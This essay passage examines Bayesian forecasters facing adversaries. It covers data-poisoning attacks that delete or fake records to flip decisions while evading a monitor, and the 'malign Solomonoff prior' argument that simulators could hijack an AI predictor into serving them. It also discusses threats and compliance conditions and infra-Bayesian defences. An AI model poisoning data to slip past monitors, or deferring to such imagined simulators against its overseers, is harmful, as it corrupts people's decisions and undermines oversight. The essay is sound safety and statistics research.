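Belot objects that a Bayesian must be certain that she will succeed, even if she knows that the problem is practically designed to defeat her. He doesn't blame Bayesians for failing, since no method succeeds on every sequence in such problems, and any open-minded method, Bayesian or not, fails on typical ones.

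The objection depends on what "typical" means. *Pride and Probability* stresses that Belot's notion is topological and has nothing to do with probability. By the same standard, sequences in which the share of ones converges to any limit are atypical, so topological typicality is a poor guide to what coins or the weather will do. This weakens Belot's case against a forecaster who faces nature, but it doesn't help one who faces an opponent, because the opponent can deliberately pick a sequence on which the forecaster fails.

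Other replies change the theory. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who reject this requirement can doubt that they will reach the truth, and *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* examines the argument with and without it. Critics answer that the probabilities of Bayesians with such doubts can also converge to certainty in a falsehood, which is worse. Dawid believed that his general conclusion would survive without countable additivity. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, argues that Belot's objection works against agents with a single prior but does not extend neatly to agents with a set of priors, and sees this as a reason to prefer sets of priors.

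### Changing the records

Few opponents can dictate every outcome, but an insider may be able to edit the records a forecaster learns from. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) models an insider who knows the forecaster's model, data and payoffs, and alters recent observations to change the forecaster's decision. In one example, a company can place an advertisement on a web page for 100 and earns 0.95 per visitor. It needs about 105 visitors to break even and forecasts about 80. The insider adds fake visits during the 20 periods before the decision, which raises the forecast above 105. The company then buys the advertisement and loses 24 on average if its original forecast was right.

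The company follows something like Dawid's advice and monitors its own model. For each observation, it calculates $H_t$, the probability its model gave to that observation divided by the probability an alternative model gave to it. It then tracks

$$V_t=H_t\min(1,V_{t-1})$$

which falls when one observation, or a run of recent ones, fits the model badly. The insider looks for the alteration that changes the decision while keeping the lowest value of $V_t$ as high as possible. The fake data therefore look like what the company already expects.

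In Naveiro's second example, a supermarket should stock 136 units of a product for the weekend. An insider can get it to stock 116 by gradually lowering the recorded sales of the previous three weekends, and the monitor doesn't detect this. Changing the numbers as little as possible also brings the stock down to 116, but the monitor detects it. So a limit on the size of the changes is a poor model of an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

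An attacker can mislead a forecaster even if every record she sees is genuine. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who may only delete true observations or repeat them. If observation $X_i$ appears $w_i$ times, the posterior becomes

$$\pi_w(\theta\mid X)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\prod_i p(X_i\mid\theta)^{w_i}$$

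The attacker can make a limited number of changes to the data, and he tries to bring the victim's posterior as close as possible, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to one he has chosen. Carreau and colleagues call the victim an oblivious Bayesian, meaning that her model doesn't include an adversary. The judge knew how the prosecutor produced the evidence, so her posteriors had to average to her prior. The victim's posteriors don't have to average to her prior, because she misunderstands where her data come from.

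A longer record doesn't help, as the coin example shows. If 50 of 100 recorded outcomes are ones, Laplace's rule gives a forecast of 0.5. Deleting ten of the ones lowers it to $41/92=0.446$. In a very long record, deleting about 9% of the entries, all of them ones, lowers the forecast to 0.45, and the extra data make the forecaster more certain of this wrong number.

An attacker who chooses the right records may need far fewer deletions. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) let the attacker target a single estimate or decision instead of a whole posterior. They test this on a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. A regulator must decide whether to order work costing 2,000 on a new home in Lake County. The expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so she should order the work. A developer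 deletes seven homes from the data, all outside Lake County. The model uses other counties to help estimate this one, so the deletions lower the expected cost to 1,976 and she does nothing. By the original estimate, her expected loss from this is 188. Naveiro and colleagues picked Lake County because the decision there was fairly close, so deleting seven homes wouldn't reverse every such decision.

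Their other real example is a survey of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The full data link frequent flooding to more zinc in the soil, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples lowers the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. A check for outliers might miss the deletion, because the missing samples lie all along the river and are not just the most extreme ones. Deleting the 20 samples that individually most supported the effect worked much less well. In a simulated example, an attacker could also make an estimate look far less certain while barely moving it.

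The attacker in these tests knows the data and the model exactly, so the results show how vulnerable a forecaster is to an insider. A less informed attacker would presumably need to delete more records. Analysts can run the same calculation on their own data to find out how few records their conclusions depend on.

### A forecaster with a range of forecasts

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives the forecaster a set of priors instead of one. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* cites Walley's 1991 work for the use of such models in statistics.) Each prior counts for as much as $s$ earlier observations, but the priors disagree about how many of those were ones. After $r$ ones in $n$ rounds, her forecasts run across the interval

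$$\left[\frac{r}{n+s},\ \frac{r+s}{n+s}\right]$$

When $s=2$, the midpoint of her interval is the estimate from Laplace's rule. The interval runs from 0 to 1 at the start and from 0.49 to 0.51 after 100 alternating outcomes.

If she follows the maxmin rule and can refuse bets, she loses nothing to the original opponent, whereas the Bayesian lost 100 units. One half lies inside her interval in every round, so she turns down all 100 bets at even odds.

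The maxmin forecaster loses this protection once the opponent can also set prices. Suppose that in each round he chooses an outcome to prevent and offers her a ticket that pays 1 if it occurs, priced just below the lowest probability she gives it. After 100 rounds, for example, he can sell her a ticket on 1 for 0.48 and then make the outcome 0. Over the first 100 rounds she loses about 46.8, while the Bayesian, offered the same tickets at just below her own forecasts, loses about 51.0. Refusing to bet protects the maxmin forecaster only when the price lies inside her interval, whose width, $s/(n+s)$, shrinks towards zero. Her set of priors offers no more general guarantee, because under every prior in it, the outcomes are tosses of a coin rather than the choices of an opponent who reacts to her.

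A larger $s$ only delays this. With $s=20$, her interval after 100 rounds would still be 0.42 to 0.58. If she set no upper limit on $s$, the interval would stay at 0 to 1 whatever she saw, since some prior in the set would always outweigh the data. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this failure to learn, which results from keeping the set as wide as complete ignorance seems to require.

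A set of priors doesn't repair corrupted data either. Suppose half of all outcomes are ones, and an insider deletes a tenth of the records, all of them ones:

| Original records | Interval from full data | Interval after deletion | Interval if she allows for a tenth missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.417 to 0.583 | 0.364 to 0.545 | 0.333 to 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.435 to 0.457 | 0.392 to 0.510 |
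| 1,000 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.443 to 0.446 | 0.399 to 0.501 |

With ten records, her interval still contains the true frequency after the deletion, but with 100 it doesn't, and she would sell a ticket worth 0.50 for 0.46. Deleting three 1s is enough to push the true frequency just outside her interval, whether the record has 100 entries or a million, because the deletions only have to outnumber the two imaginary observations behind her priors.

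Caution can still raise the number of records an attacker has to delete. In the radon case, ordering the work is the safe option because its cost is fixed. After the attack, the expected health cost was only 24 below the cost of the work, so a maxmin regulator whose set included a prior that raised the estimate by more than 24 would still have ordered it. The developer would have had to delete more homes from the data to change her decision.

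For her interval to cover the truth again, the forecaster has to widen her beliefs about how the records reached her. The last column of the table assumes that up to a tenth of the records may be missing and that the missing records could have been all ones or all zeros. Naveiro and colleagues point out that existing Bayesian defences that model the attacker deal with manipulation at prediction time, and propose extending them to poisoned data. In the coin example, simply allowing for the worst case keeps her interval about a tenth wide however many records she collects, and she must turn down every bet priced inside it.

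## Simulators who target a universal prior

The forecaster's opponent had to control her outcomes or her records. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano described counterparties who control neither, because they live in another universe. They can influence an agent only if its prior gives their universe some weight. Christiano argued that the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, does this.

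Solomonoff's prior covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. Let $U$ be a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let $\ell(p)$ be the length of program $p$ in bits. The total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, the learner divides $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$. Suppose only two programs fit the record so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs a 1 next, and the other is 13 bits long and outputs a 0. The odds of a 1 are then $2^3$, or 8 to 1.

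If the data come from a computable process, this learner's predictions become accurate after enough observations, a standard result that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates. No computer can calculate $M$ exactly, but a program can approximate it more and more closely. The weights depend on the choice of $U$. If one universal computer can simulate another with a 50-bit program, switching from the second to the first makes a hypothesis at most 50 bits longer.

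The token platform had to learn its user's prior by experiment, but anyone in any universe can write down Solomonoff's formula.

### How the simulators would do it

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains Christiano's argument more fully. The prior penalises a program's length and ignores its running time. The Earth's starting state takes more bits to describe than a whole universe's, so a program that simulates a universe from the beginning can outweigh one that simulates only the Earth. Some of these universes would probably produce intelligent life.

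Suppose the inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They can infer that anyone who uses Solomonoff's prior gives weight to a program that simulates their universe and outputs some part of it, such as the state of one location at regular intervals. They then work out which other universes contain people who use the prior for important decisions, and what those people have observed. They write these observations in the places that a short program is most likely to read. A program that reads those places now predicts the user's data as well as the correct hypothesis does. Just before an important decision, they change the output so that the user expects something false and acts in their favour.

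Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns hostile need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because it specifies only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the inhabitants devise the hostile plan themselves. Their planning adds to the program's running time but not to its length.

All the user's data are genuine. The simulators can't reach the user's universe, so they gain only if they care about what happens there. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. If so, fewer civilisations would run such simulations.

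### The cost of locating the predictor

The honest hypothesis has to describe the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and where in the universe the data come from. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, calls this last part a bridge rule. It might specify a camera on a certain planet and how its pixels become bits. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she argues that simulators could write their output in something much easier to describe than pixels, such as electron spins. If this saved a hundred bits, the hostile hypothesis would be $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as likely as the honest one.

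Wyeth quotes a similar calculation by Wei Dai. If both universes have the same laws, the laws cancel, and the hostile program is shorter by

$$k=(I_P+L_P)-(I_A+L_A)$$

where $I$ is the length of the starting conditions, $L$ is the length of the description that locates the data, and the subscripts stand for the predictor's universe and the simulators' universe.

Nobody knows the value of $k$. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could describe a suitable universe based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, and allows a range from 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu estimates that the observations that identify an important decision made with this prior take up a million bytes or more. But a short program can generate a long record, so one can't infer the length of the honest program from the size of the record.

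Simulators may also gain by choosing their targets. Xu supposes that they would concentrate on the one universe in a million, or in a billion, whose users happen to have picked a computer on which the simulators' universe has a short description. They might also care about only one decision in a thousand. Together these choices would make up for 30 to 40 bits. An honest program could also narrow its search to important decisions, but it would need code that defines "important", whereas the simulators can use their judgement.

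In Dai's version, simulators run a trillion copies of the predictor's world, each with roughly the weight of the original. A commenter under Wyeth's post objects that a trillion copies don't have a trillion times the weight of one, because picking one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. Unless some copies are easier to locate, all of them together have about as much weight as a single copy would.

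Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument but now finds no obvious logical flaw in it. Solomonoff's hypotheses don't assume that the predictor is a machine inside the universe. The data could as easily have come from the inside of a star, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to place the sensor on an inhabited planet. Simulators look specifically for decision-makers, so their hypothesis can leave out most of those bits. But it needs other bits to describe the simulators' universe, and Wyeth doubts that it saves many more bits than it adds.

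The hostile hypothesis must also specify when the simulators intervene. At most 2,047 moments have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, so most later moments need longer descriptions, which makes interventions less likely as time passes. Wyeth concludes that the predictor eventually learns that it isn't in such a simulation, but that the possibility could affect it for many years, particularly around important decisions.

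### Competition and computing power

Civilisations that want different things might cancel out each other's influence, but Xu answers that one simple universe could dominate any given decision because weight falls so quickly with length. Even simulators in a hundred equally simple universes could take turns by each intervening with a probability of 1%, which would reduce each universe's weight by the equivalent of about 6.6 bits. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, suggests that simulators also share an interest in getting the user to hand power to an AI that would estimate what all the likely simulators want and serve them. Wyeth thinks coordination would be difficult, because civilisations in computable universes can't calculate the prior and so may find it hard to reason about one another.

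Simulators also can't observe which part of their universe the program outputs. In the Game of Life, the easiest cells to specify are those that were alive at the start, long before anyone could control them. Xu replies that simulators can write to many plausible places at once. Specifying a late time to start reading needn't take many bits, since some very large numbers have short descriptions, and the honest program has to start reading at a late time too.

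The limits of computation raise a more basic problem. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that if $M$ is uncomputable, no computable universe contains anyone who uses it exactly, and simulators can't simulate a universe that contains such a user. They could study people who use an approximation, but their influence on $M$ may not carry over to that approximation. The simulators also face a delay. A user whose predictions include the simulators' program is running a copy of the simulators, so when they simulate the user, they also run a slower copy of themselves. By the time that copy produces its output, the simulators have already passed that point in their own history.

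Commenters reply that simulators could guess instead of simulating everything, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess whose advice the government will trust. Nostalgebraist answers that each approximation would contain a cruder one, and that nobody has shown the errors stay small. Another commenter adds that if the simulators' message depends on a forecast of that message, the only consistent forecast may be random noise, as it is when the simulators try to do the opposite of what is forecast.

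### Whether real learning systems resemble the prior

A practical predictor can't wait for a program to simulate a universe. The speed prior, a variant of Solomonoff's, therefore adds a penalty of one bit for each doubling of a program's running time. A hostile program with a hundred-bit advantage in length would lose that advantage if it took $2^{100}$ times as many steps as the honest one. Xu mentions Evan Hubinger's counterargument that fast programs can be hostile too, since a program that is fast overall may find and run slower ones.

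One of Wyeth's commenters goes further and considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, which gives a computable predictor with an error bound like Solomonoff's. Another commenter objects that the time limit would also exclude any full simulation of the real universe. The predictor would have to find shortcuts, and the error bound doesn't rule out a shortcut that almost always predicts well but fails on purpose at a chosen moment.

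*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Even if they match its predictions closely on ordinary text, they wouldn't necessarily give weight to simulators, whose programs are far too slow for any real computer to run. But an AI might come to give simulators weight by reasoning about them. Matolcsi imagines an oracle that doesn't need Solomonoff's prior to decide it is probably in a simulation, because simulations of important decisions are numerous and take few resources to run. In a comment under Xu's post, Kosoy similarly argues that the problem requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated from the agent's own viewpoint, and enough intelligence to work out what simulators would want.

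Wyeth nevertheless guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, and Matolcsi thinks the issue probably won't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term.

### A decision when the hypotheses differ by *k* bits

Suppose an honest and a hostile hypothesis have predicted every past observation equally well, and the hostile program is $k$ bits shorter. The odds on the hostile hypothesis are then $2^k$ to 1, however many observations there have been, because the data favour neither hypothesis.

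The agent must decide whether to hand some of its resources to a program that would serve the simulators. If the honest hypothesis is true, complying costs $c$ and refusing costs nothing. Under the hostile hypothesis, complying costs nothing and refusing brings a punishment of $t$. The expected loss from complying is $c/(1+2^k)$, and the expected loss from refusing is $2^kt/(1+2^k)$. A Bayesian therefore complies if

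$$2^k\,t>c$$

| Bits by which the hostile program is shorter | Probability of the hostile hypothesis | Punishment needed to make a Bayesian comply |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576$c$ |
| −10 | 0.1% | 1,024$c$ |
| 0 | 50% | $c$ |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.00098$c$ |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 0.00000095$c$ |

Doubling the threatened punishment offsets one extra bit of length in the hostile program. If the honest hypothesis is true, complying causes the agent harm of $c$ and refusing causes none. If payoffs have no limit, a large enough threat works at any $k$. If the largest possible loss is 1,000$c$, the agent ignores every threat when the hostile program is at least ten bits longer than the honest one.

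Higher stakes in the real world can also protect the agent. Matolcsi notes that a decision may shape a whole universe if it is real, but only a short simulation if it isn't. When $k=20$, an oracle that reports only probabilities will be almost certain that refusing brings punishment. But an agent will still refuse if the real decision matters two million times as much to it as the simulated one, because $2^{20}$ is about one million. This protection weakens if the simulators can provide rewards from their own universe's resources.

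Threats and promises also differ in what the agent learns by complying. Suppose the simulators promise a reward $G$ for compliance instead of threatening a punishment. The Bayesian's condition for complying is the same, with $G$ in place of $t$, but if it complies and receives nothing, the hostile hypothesis is refuted. By the log-loss bound, a hostile hypothesis with a lead of $k$ bits can survive only about $k$ failed forecasts to which the learner gave at least even odds. Kosoy warns that a single false forecast may be enough if it leads the agent to do something irreversible, such as replacing itself with a different AI.

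An agent that always gives in to a threat never learns what would happen if it refused. It loses $c$ every time, and its observations stay consistent with the hostile hypothesis, so it is in a self-confirming equilibrium. Leike and Hutter (2015) use a similar mechanism against AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They construct a "dogmatic" universal prior that makes AIXI stick to any computable policy they choose.

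Some of Wyeth's commenters think a better decision theory would solve the problem. They argue that simulators have no reason to copy an agent that predictably ignores them, because copying it wouldn't change its behaviour. Others reply that the agent has to judge from its beliefs whether this argument applies, and those beliefs come from the same prior that the simulators target.

### A range of values for *k*

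The choice of universal computer changes $k$, so an agent might reasonably consider a range from $k_l$ to $k_h$. Under the maxmin rule, refusing looks worst at $k_h$ and complying looks worst at $k_l$. The agent gives in to a threat if

$$\frac{t}{1+2^{-k_h}}>\frac{c}{1+2^{k_l}}$$

When the simulators promise a reward, refusing is a safe option, and the agent complies only if $2^{k_l}G>c$.

| Range of $k$ | Threat or promise needed for a Bayesian at the midpoint | Threat needed for a maxmin agent | Promise needed for a maxmin agent |
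|---|---|---|---|
| −30 to −10 | 1,048,576$c$ | 1,025$c$ | 1,073,741,824$c$ |
| −10 to 10 | $c$ | $c$ | 1,024$c$ |
| 10 to 30 | 0.00000095$c$ | 0.00098$c$ | 0.00098$c$ |

The maxmin agent resists promises better than the Bayesian in every row. If its set of priors also includes one that assigns probability 1 to the honest hypothesis, it ignores all promises, for the same reason that the trader who could refuse bets was protected.

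Threats work differently because refusing is no longer safe. The maxmin agent gives in to a threat about a thousand times smaller than the smallest one that would move the Bayesian if the hostile hypothesis is probably false. It is harder to threaten than the Bayesian if the hypothesis is probably true, because it also considers the case where complying is most likely to be a mistake. If its set contains every probability from 0 to 1, it gives in whenever $t$ exceeds $c$, however long the hostile program is.

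A punishment that arrives whatever the agent does normally doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers the value of both options equally. But if the set includes certainty that the hostile hypothesis is true, and $t$ is larger than $c$, both options have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to avoid the cost of complying.

### What infra-Bayesianism offers

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that uses sets of probability distributions and a generalisation of them (nLab, *infra-Bayesianism*). An earlier interview, AXRP (2021), describes two problems the theory addresses. The true environment may be one the agent cannot consider, or it may simulate the agent and reward or punish it now for what it would do later. Both problems arise here because no real learner can fully simulate its own universe.

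An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might specify that every second bit is zero and leave the others open. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, but it can still weight the hypotheses:

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\min_{p\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]$$

If the honest and hostile hypotheses are separate and each makes precise predictions, this agent chooses as a Bayesian would and gives in when $2^kt>c$. If a single hypothesis leaves open whether simulators will punish refusal, the agent gives in when $t>c$. So the worst-case rule alone doesn't solve the problem.

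A later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is meant to reduce $k$ itself. Its hypotheses describe the universe and the computations that run in it, including the agent, from no particular viewpoint, so the honest hypothesis needs no bridge rule. If this shortened the honest program by a hundred bits relative to the hostile one, an 80-bit advantage for the simulators would become a 20-bit disadvantage. A Bayesian would then ignore any threat below about a million times $c$, but a maxmin agent that was unsure of $k$ could still give in to much smaller threats.

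The physicalist agent also treats only copies of itself with a continuous history as under its control. If simulators start a copy just before an important decision and give it false memories, the agent leaves that copy's behaviour out of its calculation. Kosoy introduced this condition so that the agent could trust its memory enough to learn. Simulators could still meet the condition by running the agent's whole history.

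Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, so an AI wouldn't conclude that it was in a simulation when people with the same evidence had no reason to. As of the 2022 interview, she had proved neither this nor any bound on the agent's losses. She expected a simple bound to hold when an experiment that causes the agent no loss can reveal which universe it is in, but simulators who reproduce the result of every experiment until the crucial decision would leave the agent without such an experiment. She also thought an agent with ordinary hypotheses and access to a computer might discover physicalism by itself, which would reduce the problem even without a special design.
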